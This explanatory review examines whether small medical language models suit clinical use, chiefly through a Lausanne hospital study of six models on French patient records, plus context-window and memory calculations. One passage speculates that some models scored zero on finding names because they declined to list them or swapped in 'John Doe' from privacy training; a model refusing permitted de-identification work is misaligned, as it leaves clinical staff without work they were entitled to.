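# Are Small Medical Language Models Adequate for Clinical Use?

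## Small medical language models and what clinical work asks of them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. It produces letters, summaries and answers to questions in this way. A medical model is a language model trained further, or from the start, on medical text such as research abstracts, treatment guidelines and examination questions. Hospitals are interested in small medical models because they can run on the hospital's own machines, so patient records never leave the building. Whether these models are good enough for clinical work is disputed, and depends a good deal on the task.

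These fragments are called tokens. Common words are usually a single token and rarer words are split into several, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the answer. This limit matters when a patient's record is long.

Parameters are the numbers a language model uses to predict what comes next in a text, and training adjusts them. A model with eight billion parameters is called an "8B" model. Models with more parameters can generally store more facts but need more expensive hardware. The cutoff for "small" is a convention. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (Garg, Raza and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sets it at 7B because larger models typically need high-end graphics cards, the processors that do the calculating. Some earlier studies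 included models of up to 20B. For a hospital with its own server, a cutoff of about 30B is more useful, since that is roughly what one or a few graphics cards can run.

### How developers make a medical model

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict each next token in an enormous body of unlabelled text and adjusting its parameters slightly whenever the prediction is off. The resulting model writes fluently and has learned many facts. Continued pretraining repeats this process on an existing model with text from a new field, such as medical papers. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to do as it is asked. Fine-tuning, more generally, means training an existing model on labelled examples of a task, such as a few thousand letters in which staff have marked every patient's name.

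A developer can leave any of these steps out. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, built Meditron-7B, for example, by continuing the pretraining of the general model Llama 2 on PubMed abstracts and clinical guidelines, but gave it no instruction tuning. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) included Meditron-7B because it lacked this tuning, and on one set of yes, no or maybe questions the model almost never produced a usable answer. It may well have learned the medicine, but nothing in its training had taught it to answer questions. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the 4B version of its medical model MedGemma comes both with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned version is the better starting point for most uses.

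Developers can also work in the other order, starting with a general model that already follows instructions (the parent model) and training it on medicine. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) did this with six parent models. The team assembled about 534,000 training examples from public medical question sets, 14,192 clinical guidelines and short patient cases modelled on ones that clinicians had written. A larger general model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the answers. When a question had a reference answer, the larger model got up to eight attempts to reach it, and the team discarded the question if every attempt failed. Four clinicians rewrote the prompts that generated the questions. Even so, a clinician who checked 60 items from an early version rejected ten of them, and the team changed the procedure. The medical training also sharply lowered scores for following general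 instructions in four of the six models.

The models below illustrate the range. The sizes and training texts for BioGPT and BioMistral come from the survey by Garg and colleagues, and the dates are those of the papers that introduced the two models.

| Model | Date | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT | 2022 | 347 million and 1.5B | Medical from the start: PubMed abstracts |
| Meditron-7B | 2023 | 7B | Llama 2 plus continued pretraining |
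| BioMistral | February 2024 | 7B | Mistral 7B plus continued pretraining on open-access papers |
| MedGemma 1 | May and July 2025 | 4B and 27B | Gemma 3 plus medical text and images |
| MeditronFO | May 2026 | 8B to 70B | Six instruction-tuned parents plus medical questions and answers |
| MedGemma 2 | December 2026 | E4B and 26B | Gemma 4 plus further medical training |

The newest small medical language model, MedGemma 2, is two days old. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the larger version has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. This design makes the model faster but does not reduce the storage it needs.

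### Stored knowledge and the text in the prompt

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a cardiologist has just added amiodarone for an irregular heartbeat. If a nurse asks a model which dose of warfarin the discharge letter gives, the model only has to find the answer in the prompt and copy it. If she asks whether the two drugs are safe together, the letter may not include the answer. The model then has to use stored knowledge, the facts held in its parameters, to tell her that amiodarone strengthens the effect of warfarin and can lead to bleeding.

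The usual tests also differ in whether they supply the information needed to answer. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, which a model must answer from memory. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract containing the evidence for each answer. A small model has fewer parameters for storing facts, so it would probably fall further behind larger models on MedQA. A poor result there does not necessarily mean the model will do poorly on work where the hospital supplies the text.

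Developers can also let a model read facts as text instead of relying on it to recall them. According to Faisal, MedGemma 2 can query a hospital's record system and cite passages from the hospital's own care guidelines. This helps only when the model sends the right query and uses the results.

### Why hospitals want to run models themselves

The first requirement of clinical work is data protection. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) comes from Lausanne University Hospital, where regulation prohibits sending patient data to outside services. The paper cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Neither law bans outside processing altogether, and some hospitals contract with cloud companies. Many others can't or won't, because their own policies and ethical commitments are stricter than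 the law.

The hardware a hospital already owns also limits which models it can run. The Lausanne group had three older graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and left out 70B models. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a similar memory limit in a device for breast cancer team meetings. MedGemma 27B fitted into the device's memory at 8 bits per parameter, while Palmyra-Med, a 70B medical model, had to be rounded much more coarsely, to 3 bits. The developers found MedGemma's case summaries more complete and continued with that model. Faisal puts a compressed MedGemma 2 that runs on a phone at 4 to 5 gigabytes, though Google has published no accuracy figures for that version.

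Cost is harder to estimate. Garg and colleagues estimate that small, compressed models use 10 to 100 times less energy. A hospital that owns its graphics card pays no fee per request, but it does pay staff to keep the server running.

Control over model versions deserves more attention than it gets. A company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, and a hospital that tested the old version must test again. A model stored on the hospital's own disk stays the same until someone replaces it. Google Research's *MedGemma* emphasizes this advantage, promising developers full control over privacy, infrastructure and modifications. MedGemma is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone who accepts the terms can download its parameters, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues object that nobody can audit such a model completely without the training data and the training procedure.

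A hospital can use both small and large models. Google's *MedGemma* overview suggests having the small model process private data locally and then send anonymised requests to a larger model elsewhere. Patient privacy then depends on how well the requests are anonymised.

### Clinical tasks, from easy to hard

The easiest task is to find a single fact in a note, such as a dose or the date of an operation. The answer is in the note, and a reader can check it in seconds.

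Labelling means marking every passage of a certain kind, or sorting whole documents into categories. A hospital may want every name and telephone number removed from its letters before researchers see them, or a list of all patients whose cancer immunotherapy inflamed the liver or the bowel. The model has to find every instance and judge whether it counts, because the word "hepatitis" in a letter may refer to an infection twenty years ago.

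Coding assigns each diagnosis a code from a catalogue such as the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. The characters in a code show its place in the catalogue's hierarchy. Garg and colleagues explain that splitting codes into tokens that don't line up with these characters obscures the structure of the coding system. They cite an evaluation in which every model did poorly at looking up codes and often gave imprecise or invented ones.

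When translating a letter, a model must preserve all of its content, including every drug, dose and negation. Summarising requires the model to decide what the next doctor needs to know, and a reader can't detect an omission from the summary alone. A summary for the patient must also avoid jargon while keeping the instructions correct.

Proposing a diagnosis and treatment is the most demanding task. The model receives the history, examination findings and laboratory values before anyone has written down the answer. It has to weigh them against each other and draw on a large amount of stored knowledge, and a plausible-sounding mistake can harm a patient.

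The order is only rough. At Lausanne, clinicians were satisfied with the translations of several models that did badly at labelling.

### What "adequate" means

Whether a model is adequate depends on the task, what the model is compared with, the consequences of an error, and who checks the output, so calling a model adequate means little unless all four are specified.

An evaluation may compare a small model with a clinician doing the same job, a larger model, or a classifier trained only for that task, and the choice can reverse the verdict. A small model that finds most of the names in a letter looks useful if the alternative is no tool, but poor if a purpose-trained classifier on the same server finds nearly all of them. Whether someone checks the output matters as much. A clerk who rereads every letter can quickly fix a missed name, but the same miss breaches confidentiality if the letters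 go straight to an outside company.

Xu and colleagues propose that each hospital decide for itself whether a model is adequate, in four steps: define the task and the errors that matter, build a test set from local records, measure performance, reasoning and safety, and study the failures before changing the deployment. They add that serious failures in as few as ten cases are enough to show that a system is unreliable. That is fair, but it is much harder to show with a small test that a system is reliable. Even if a model writes twenty letters in a row without an error, its true error rate could still be nearly 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

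Examination scores are not enough to show that a model is adequate for clinical use. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with near-maximum scores on licensing questions did markedly worse on decision support and administrative tasks from real practice. Google states that MedGemma 1's outputs are not meant to inform diagnosis or treatment directly and that all of them need independent verification. Whoever builds a product with the model is therefore responsible for showing that the product is adequate.

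### The case for and the case against

The case for small medical models is that much of the work hospitals want done is reading text that already contains the facts. A model with modest medical knowledge may be enough for this, and a hospital can afford to fine-tune a small one on its own examples. The data stay inside the hospital, the model version stays fixed, and a person can check the output against the source. Small models are also improving quickly, so negative findings about 2024 models may no longer hold. The small version of MedGemma 2 answers 82.3 percent of MedQA questions correctly, against 69.1 percent for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

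There are four main doubts about small medical language models. They may be unable to process a long patient record, or may process it but fail to use the information in it. They don't reliably follow instructions, and medical training can make this worse. They store less clinical knowledge, which matters most where mistakes are most dangerous. Finally, larger general models may outperform them even without medical training, in which case a hospital would do better to buy more hardware and run one of those.

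## Six small models tested at Lausanne University Hospital

A study from Lausanne University Hospital is relevant to all four doubts because it used the hospital's own records instead of examination questions. Xu and colleagues gave six small models seven tasks on French patient records and published the results in September 2026. They concluded that such models can find a plainly stated fact in a letter but are inadequate for more complex work. That conclusion is hard to dispute for these six models, used straight after download. But the team tested no larger models, so the study doesn't show whether small size was the cause.

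### Choosing the models

The team considered models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters that had been pretrained on enough French and could handle at least 8,000 tokens at once. That minimum is sensible because some of the hospital's letters run to 3,000 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens, and a translation needs about as many again. The minimum excluded BioGPT and BioMistral-7B. The team also excluded two other medical models, BioMedGPT-LM-7B because it had no instruction tuning and MedLM because its parameters are not public.

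Four general models remained: Mistral Small (24B) from the French company Mistral, Phi4 (14B) from Microsoft, Falcon3 (10B) from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Llama 3.1 (8B) from Meta. Both medical models came from EPFL's Meditron project, so the study's findings about medical models concern only that family. Meditron3-Phi4 (14B) is based on Phi4, and Meditron3-8B is based on Llama 3.1.

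It is doubtful whether the two Meditron models met the team's own requirement for instruction tuning. OpenMeditron's *Phi4 Meditron-3[14B]*, the developers' description of the larger model, says that the Meditron-3 models have "NOT been fine-tuned or instruction-tuned", and EPFLiGHT's *Meditron3-8B* says the same of the smaller one. The team left out BioMedGPT-LM-7B for that reason. Yet *Llama-3-Meditron*, the developers' paper on the Llama versions, describes a set of 607,000 instruction examples, 62 percent of them examination questions. The models were most likely instruction-tuned, but narrowly. None of the medical examples in that set involves translating a letter or listing the names in it.

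In *Expanding the Meditron Protocol*, a master's thesis from the Meditron team, Boisson (2025) tested how well models follow instructions. On about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.2 and Meditron3-8B scored 22.0.

The Llama comparison is further complicated because EPFLiGHT names the untuned Llama 3.1 8B as the parent of Meditron3-8B, whereas the hospital tested the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. A difference between the two models tested could come from Meta's tuning as easily as from the medical training. Comparing Phi4 with Meditron3-Phi4 better isolates the effect of medical training.

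### Old graphics cards and plain instructions

Developers distribute most of these models with 16 bits per parameter, in a number format that the hospital's older Nvidia cards could not process. The team used 32 bits instead, which doubled the memory needed. A 24B model then takes up 96 gigabytes, but the three cards had a total of 72. The software moved whatever did not fit to the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower. Xu and colleagues do not report response times, which a hospital with similar equipment would want to know.

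All the tests were zero-shot, meaning each model received an instruction and the text, without worked examples, a search tool or training for the task. The team reasoned that examples take up space in a limited context window and make results vary, and that most hospitals lack the computing power for fine-tuning. The scores therefore measure how the models perform before a hospital tries to improve them.

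### Planted sentences

For the easiest task, the team took 500 discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words and hid two invented sentences in half of them. The first, a quarter of the way through, named a dinosaur Jackson, and the second, three quarters of the way through, gave Jackson's colour as purple. The models had to give the dinosaur's colour, which required connecting two sentences half a letter apart.

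The study scored the answers by precision, the share of a model's answers that were right, and recall, the share of the hidden answers that it found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of 99.81 percent, Mistral Small 99.71, Falcon3 97.74 and Phi4 92.78. Meditron3-8B scored 88.71 and was the only model that gave wrong answers as well as missing right ones. Meditron3-Phi4 came last at about 76 percent. It missed nearly four in ten of the hidden answers, while Phi4, the model it is based on, missed about one in seven.

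The best models did well, which is evidence against the concern that small models lose track of a letter halfway through. But a dinosaur stands out in a discharge letter. The study did not test whether a model could answer a nurse's question about the current warfarin dose when the letter contains many other numbers, some of them out of date.

### Names, dates and telephone numbers

In a labelling task, the team asked the models to find names, ages, addresses, telephone numbers, dates, times and identification numbers in 3,687 documents that people had annotated. The team averaged the F1 scores for each category, so that rare categories counted as much as common ones. Phi4, Meditron3-Phi4 and Falcon3 each scored 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral Small scored 0.33, Llama 3.1 0.20 and Meditron3-8B 0.00.

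The baseline was a RoBERTa-type model, a compact network that labels text but cannot write it. Members of the team had fine-tuned a French version on 3,010 annotated documents from the same hospital, and it scored 0.94.

The two overall figures seem to be different kinds of average. A plain average of the seven printed categories gives 0.39 for Phi4 and 0.90 for RoBERTa. Weighting the categories by frequency reproduces RoBERTa's 0.94, but would raise the best language model, Falcon3, to 0.51. Xu and colleagues also cite the same earlier project for both the training and test documents, without explaining how they kept the two sets separate. RoBERTa's lead is too large for either issue to overturn it.

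The scores for single categories are more revealing than the averages:

| Model | Names | Dates | Times | Telephone numbers | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Phi4 14B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Falcon3 10B | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
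| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the six models scored zero on names. Four of those five found times of day reasonably well, and it is hard to believe that a model can recognise "14:30" but never a surname. The sixth, Mistral Small, found most names but hardly any dates. No model scored above 0.06 on telephone numbers, most of which a simple pattern search would catch.

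Failures this uneven suggest a problem with format or refusal at least as much as inability. A model might decline to list people's names because its developers trained it to protect privacy. It might also return "Mrs Claire Dupont" where the annotators had marked only "Dupont", and get no credit if the scoring required an exact match. Xu and colleagues lean towards inability, although they expect a few worked examples to improve the scores substantially. The difference matters to a hospital because an afternoon's work on the prompt might fix a format problem.

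Meditron3-8B failed differently from the other models, answering "John Doe" every time it was asked for the name in a document. Xu and colleagues suspect that aggressive safety training taught the model to replace real names with a placeholder, but they call this explanation preliminary because they had no version without such training to compare it with.

Boisson's thesis makes that explanation less likely. The Meditron team added its safety training to later versions, and Boisson built part of the training material using Meditron3-8B's answers as examples of what to avoid. Some caution could still have come from Llama. A more ordinary explanation is that the model followed instructions poorly and produced the placeholder name common in English sample forms.

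Size alone does not explain the zeros. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, smaller than any model in the Lausanne study, reached an F1 score of 0.967 on emergency department notes. It left a name in only four of 3,000 test notes.

Including examples in the prompt may also help a lot, at least with a large model. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* reports a score of 0.898 for GPT-4, a large commercial model from OpenAI, with ten examples in the prompt. A dedicated commercial service scored 0.939 on the same records. That score measures only how well personal details were separated from everything else, which is easier than sorting them into seven kinds.

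### Side effects of immunotherapy

Some cancer drugs remove checks on the immune system, which may then attack healthy organs. The team had 400 discharge letters from the oncology department, which experts had annotated for twelve kinds of these reactions, including colitis and inflammation of the pituitary gland.

Phi4 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.35. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have found about a third of the reactions, and about two thirds of its alerts would have been false. The other models scored from 0.17 for Meditron3-8B to 0.29 for Mistral Small. Pancreatitis was the easiest category, with Phi4 and Llama 3.1 both scoring 0.67. No model scored above 0.11 on neurological reactions or 0.09 on rheumatological ones.

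Diabetes is a hard case because many cancer patients have ordinary diabetes. Phi4 scored 0.55 on it, and three of the other models scored zero.

Anyone using a list this unreliable would have to reread the letters. But the study reports no score on this task for a fine-tuned classifier or a second expert working independently, so it does not show how far 0.35 falls short of what is achievable. Phi4's lead is also uncertain, because its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.42, overlaps with those of most of the other models.

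### Translation, and what went wrong with Meditron3-Phi4

The models translated 20 discharge letters from French into English. Four clinicians rated the translations from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" on accuracy, completeness, readability, terminology, safety and structure. Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small were rated "satisfied" or better on every criterion. Phi4 and Meditron3-8B were rated around "neutral", and Meditron3-Phi4 was rated "dissatisfied" on all six.

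This was the best result for small models on any task that involved writing. However, several letters came from surgical departments and had a simple structure, which Xu and colleagues concede may have raised the models' ratings. The clinicians divided the letters among themselves, so nobody checked anyone else's ratings. English is also the easiest language to translate into, because language models are trained on more English than any other language. Xu and colleagues cite patients who speak other languages as a reason to translate letters, but many of those patients would need Portuguese or Albanian.

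The team also tried an automatic measure, which turns the original and the translation into lists of numbers representing their meaning and compares the lists. The measure ranked Phi4 ahead of the three models that the clinicians preferred, so a hospital relying on it would have chosen the wrong model.

The clinicians also noted hallucinations, meaning content that was not in the original letter. They found them in none of Mistral Small's 20 translations, one each of Llama 3.1's and Falcon3's, two each of Phi4's and Meditron3-8B's, and 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's. Meditron3-Phi4 is a version of Phi4 with added medical training, which apparently turned a passable translator into a dangerous one. Even with so few letters, a gap of 11 to 2 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

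Medical fine-tuning had also improved the model's exam performance. OpenMeditron reports that Meditron3-Phi4 answers 69.3 percent of MedQA questions correctly, against 62.8 percent for Phi4. Anyone choosing between the two by that score would have picked Meditron3-Phi4, which invented information in more than half of its letters.

Xu and colleagues blame the fine-tuning, which they report cut the model's outputs off at 1,000 tokens, although the model can take in 8,000. A 1,500-word letter needs about 2,000 tokens in translation. Their explanation is plausible because training examples teach a model when to stop as well as what to write. If none of them continues past 1,000 tokens, the model gets no practice in staying faithful to a long text.

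That may be only part of the answer. Stopping early would make a model leave things out, but it is less clear why it would make the model add things. A limit on output length also can't explain why the same model missed so many planted sentences, since the correct answer there was a single word. Both failures would make more sense if the developers had shortened whole training examples, including the prompts, because the model would then have had no practice reading long letters either. Boisson's list of training settings for this model includes no length limit, so the explanation rests on the hospital team's interpretation of the outputs. The medical training may also have weakened the model's French. OpenMeditron describes the model as mainly an English one.

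### Summaries for doctors and letters for patients

The team had the models summarize 40 discharge letters in about 300 words each. Clinicians had no time to read all the summaries, so a program scored them with ROUGE, which measures how many of the word sequences in a reference text recur in the summary. The team also penalized summaries that were too long. Llama 3.1 scored highest, at 0.169 out of 1, and Falcon3 lowest, at 0.107. Xu and colleagues concluded that all the summaries were poor.

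The scores don't support that conclusion. ROUGE measures shared wording, so a summary that says "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction" loses points even though the terms mean the same thing. The team rejected ROUGE for judging diagnoses because doctors' terse, heavily abbreviated notes share few words with a model's answer.

A more basic problem is that Xu and colleagues do not explain where the reference texts came from. If the reference was the letter itself, a 300-word summary of a 1,500-word letter could not score much above 0.2, even if it took every word from the letter. In that case, 0.169 would be close to the maximum. The summaries may well have been bad, but confirming that would require reading them.

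The models were prompted to rewrite 14 internal medicine letters in simple French for patients, and two French-speaking clinicians rated each version. The clinicians were "dissatisfied" with readability and "very dissatisfied" with tone. The models also failed to simplify the letters as measured by a standard readability formula for French. None produced text that was easier to read than the original, and some made it harder.

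Medical content scored somewhat better. Ratings for the diagnosis, completeness, safety and privacy fell between "neutral" and "satisfied". Ratings for the treatment plan and the instructions to the patient were below "neutral", which is more worrying because a patient at home acts on those parts. The favourable safety rating deserves little weight because the two clinicians' agreement on safety was low for several models after correcting for chance, and in some cases was below what chance would produce.

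### Ten neurology patients

For the hardest task, the team picked ten neurology cases at random. Each prompt contained the patient's history, consultation notes, laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings, but not the discharge letter, which would have revealed the diagnosis. The models had to propose possible diagnoses, further tests and a treatment plan, and three board-certified clinicians scored the answers independently.

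No model reached "satisfied" on any criterion, and most ratings fell between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". The clinicians agreed fairly well, so the low ratings did not come from one harsh rater. The only statistically significant difference was in treatment accuracy, where Mistral Small beat Meditron3-8B. With ten cases, the study could hardly have detected smaller differences, so the ranking of the other models means little.

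The study should have included some plans written by doctors, without telling the specialists which ones they were. A "neutral" rating is hard to interpret without that comparison, because neurology at a university hospital attracts difficult patients and specialists often disagree with their colleagues' plans too. A "dissatisfied" rating is easier to interpret, because a junior doctor on a night shift should not be given a tool whose treatment proposals leave specialists dissatisfied.

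### Was it the size?

Xu and colleagues suggest that good summaries probably require larger models than the ones they tested, and they contrast their results on diagnosis with published successes of GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2. Those models were tested on different data, mostly benchmarks, so the contrast is weak evidence. Large models may be better at this work, but they can have the same faults. In a study the team cites, GPT-4 hallucinated or left out critical details in about 40 percent of emergency department summaries.

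The team could have compared the small models directly with a larger one. A 70B model with each parameter rounded to 4 bits takes up about 35 gigabytes, which would have fitted on the hospital's cards. The team left out rounded models to avoid mixing the effects of rounding with those of size. That is a reasonable concern, but leaving them out also ruled out the only test that could have shown whether size was the problem.

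Within the range tested, size explains little. The models below are in order of size:

| Model | Planted sentences, F1 (%) | Personal data, F1 | Immune side effects, F1 | Translations with hallucinations | Summaries, penalised ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.7 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 of 20 | 0.156 |
| Phi4 14B | 92.8 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 2 of 20 | 0.141 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B | 76.0 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 11 of 20 | 0.114 |
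| Falcon3 10B | 97.7 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 1 of 20 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1 of 20 | 0.169 |
| Meditron3-8B | 88.7 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 2 of 20 | 0.144 |

Llama 3.1 beat models three times its size at finding planted sentences, and clinicians preferred its translations to Phi4's. But the two smallest models came last on personal data and on immune side effects. The personal data scores may reflect format or refusal as much as ability. Finding immune side effects requires medical judgement as well as reading, so one would expect models with less stored knowledge to do worse at it.

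The models' age is a more serious problem for anyone deciding today whether to use a small model. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and Mistral Small from January 2025. The Meditron team uploaded Meditron3-Phi4 in the same month, according to OpenMeditron's *Meditron3-Phi4-14B*. Xu and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2025, and it appeared ten months later. They acknowledge that they did not test the MedGemma family, whose first version came out six months before they submitted. They also left out models that use only part of their parameters for each token, as the larger MedGemma 2 does. The study is therefore a fair warning about small models from early 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the models a hospital would install now.

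The team's decision to give the models no examples probably lowered the scores for personal data most. It also makes the comparison with RoBERTa uneven, because RoBERTa was trained on 3,010 documents from the hospital and the small models were trained on none. Still, the comparison suggests that a hospital that already has thousands of annotated documents would be foolish to use a language model for this job without training it on them.

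### Small samples and local tests

Xu and colleagues defend the size of their samples by saying that they were testing whether the models met a minimum standard, not ranking them. Serious errors kept recurring, and they argue that more cases would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't change the conclusion. They also drew the cases at random and found no significant differences between these cases and the full collection in the number of visits, the length of stay, or the number and length of documents.

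The check on representativeness is weak because, with ten patients, only a large mismatch would have been statistically significant. Mistral Small's 20 translations without a hallucination are encouraging, but a hospital would need a few hundred like them before sending out such letters without anyone reading them first.

The authors regard their four-step protocol for local testing as the study's main contribution, and their work on personal data illustrates it. The error that mattered was a name left in the text, and they tested for it using annotated documents from their own hospital. The measurements produced the row of zeros, and reading the failures then turned up "John Doe", which no average score would have revealed.

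Xu and colleagues did not take the protocol's next step, which is to change the system in light of the failures. For later work, they recommend training on annotated records or combining the model with fixed rules that catch telephone numbers and dates. The simplest next experiment would be to run the same six models on the same documents with three worked examples in the prompt and see how many of the zeros remain.

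## Fitting long patient records into a small model

The Lausanne team left out BioGPT and BioMistral-7B because neither could handle 8,000 tokens at once. That objection was sound for medical models up to early 2024, but it no longer holds for small models in general, because context windows have grown more than a hundredfold since BioGPT. The harder question now is how well a small model uses a record that fits in its context window.

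### From 1,024 tokens to 128,000

Two early medical models, BioGPT-large (1.5B) and BioMedLM (2.7B), could handle at most 1,024 tokens, according to *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024). A 3,000-word letter in English is about 4,000 tokens, so they could take in about a quarter of it. Fine-tuning could not lengthen these windows because both models had learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text and had none for positions beyond 1,024. Newer models use rotary position encoding, a formula that works for any position, so developers can lengthen the window by training the model further on longer texts.

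BioMistral had a shorter context window than its parent, Mistral 7B, which could handle 8,000 tokens. The developers' paper, *BioMistral* (2024), gives an input length of 2,048 tokens for every version. They joined medical texts end to end to fill blocks of that length. This used the hardware efficiently, but the medical training gave the model no practice at connecting statements more than 2,048 tokens apart. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision* (Hsu and Roberts, 2024) gives a limit of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2, the parent of Meditron-7B.

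Current small models generally have much longer context windows. Google's *medgemma 27b text it*, the download page for one version of MedGemma 1, lists a window of "at least 128K tokens", and Google advertised another 27B version for interpreting records that span years. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B with windows of 128,000 tokens, and Qwen3-8B and a version of Mistral 7B with windows of 32,000. A few current models still have short windows. Llama-Poro-2, a Finnish-language version of Llama, is limited to 8,192 tokens, according to *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026).

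| Model | Size | Context window (tokens) | 4,000-token letters that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT-large, BioMedLM | 1.5B, 2.7B | 1,024 | a quarter of one |
| BioMistral | 7B | 2,048 | half of one |
| Llama 2 | 13B | 4,096 | one, with almost no room for an answer |
| Llama-Poro-2 | 8B and 70B | 8,192 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 32,000 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 128,000 | 32 |
| MedGemma 1 | 4B and 27B | at least 128,000 | 32 or more |

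### One sentence at a time

One of Hsu and Roberts's tasks was to mark every drug, dose and side effect in 505 discharge summaries with Llama 2 13B. Whole notes often exceeded the old limit of 4,096 tokens, so the researchers cut each note into sentences and gave the model one sentence at a time, each with the instructions and eight worked examples.

Llama 2 took 147 hours on a graphics card to label 505 notes, with a median of 16 minutes per note. PubMedBERT, a labelling network with 110 million parameters, labelled them all in nine minutes. Hsu and Roberts estimated that Llama 2 would need 727 days to label all 59,652 discharge summaries in the database the notes came from. Much of that time would be spent processing the same instructions and examples again. They planned to use Llama 2 only once, to produce training labels for PubMedBERT, which would then do the routine labelling.

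Splitting notes into sentences also removes information. If a note says "We started amoxicillin on Monday" and then "She stopped it because of a rash", a model that sees only the second sentence cannot tell which drug caused the rash. The context window could have held a whole paragraph, but no way of splitting the text would have let Llama 2 compare this year's letter with last year's.

### The memory a long record takes up

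A long window is useful only if the hospital's graphics card has enough memory for it. As a model processes a record, it stores two lists of numbers for every token at each layer, or stage of its calculation. The model uses the first, the key, to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones. The second, the value, holds the information the token contributes to them. Storing both means the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole record each time it produces a new token.

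Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, every key or value consists of 128 numbers, and a 16-bit number takes up 2 bytes. The memory per token is therefore

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

The parameters need another 16 gigabytes, whatever the length of the record:

| Text in the model | Tokens | Stored context | Total with parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
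| Two letters | 8,000 | 1 GB | 17 GB |
| Twenty letters | 80,000 | 10.5 GB | 26.5 GB |
| A full window | 128,000 | 17 GB | 33 GB |

One of Lausanne's 24-gigabyte cards would have 8 gigabytes left for context, enough for about 60,000 tokens, or fifteen letters. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits would shrink them to about 4 gigabytes and make room for a full window. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads, which draw information from earlier text, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values. Without that sharing, a full window would take up 67 gigabytes.

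Real systems need more memory than the formula predicts. Saukkoriipi and colleagues measured between 15.5 and 22.7 gigabytes of memory use when Llama 3.1 8B processed patient records of up to 26,739 tokens. The 7.2-gigabyte increase is about twice the predicted amount. The rest is probably temporary working memory, which depends on the software. A hospital should treat the formula as a minimum and measure memory use on its longest records before buying a graphics card.

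### Reading whole records in Finnish

Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested whether models can use a long record when they receive all of it. They used the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment, and asked up to 21 questions about each patient, such as which breast was affected and how many lymph nodes contained cancer. An oncologist answered the questions twice, two months apart. The team dropped every question on which the two answers differed, about one in eight, and listed the possible answers in the prompt. Both choices made the test easier than clinical practice, where questions can be ambiguous and come without a list of options.

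The team chose sixteen models, but two needed more than the available 160 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ten of the other fourteen. The shortest quarter of the records had up to 5,808 tokens, and the longest quarter had 11,635 to 26,739.

| Model | All records | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3 | 96.4 | 93.8 |
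| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.1 | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 74.5 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| Llama-Poro-2 70B | 90.6 (records that fit) | 92.6 | 6.2 |
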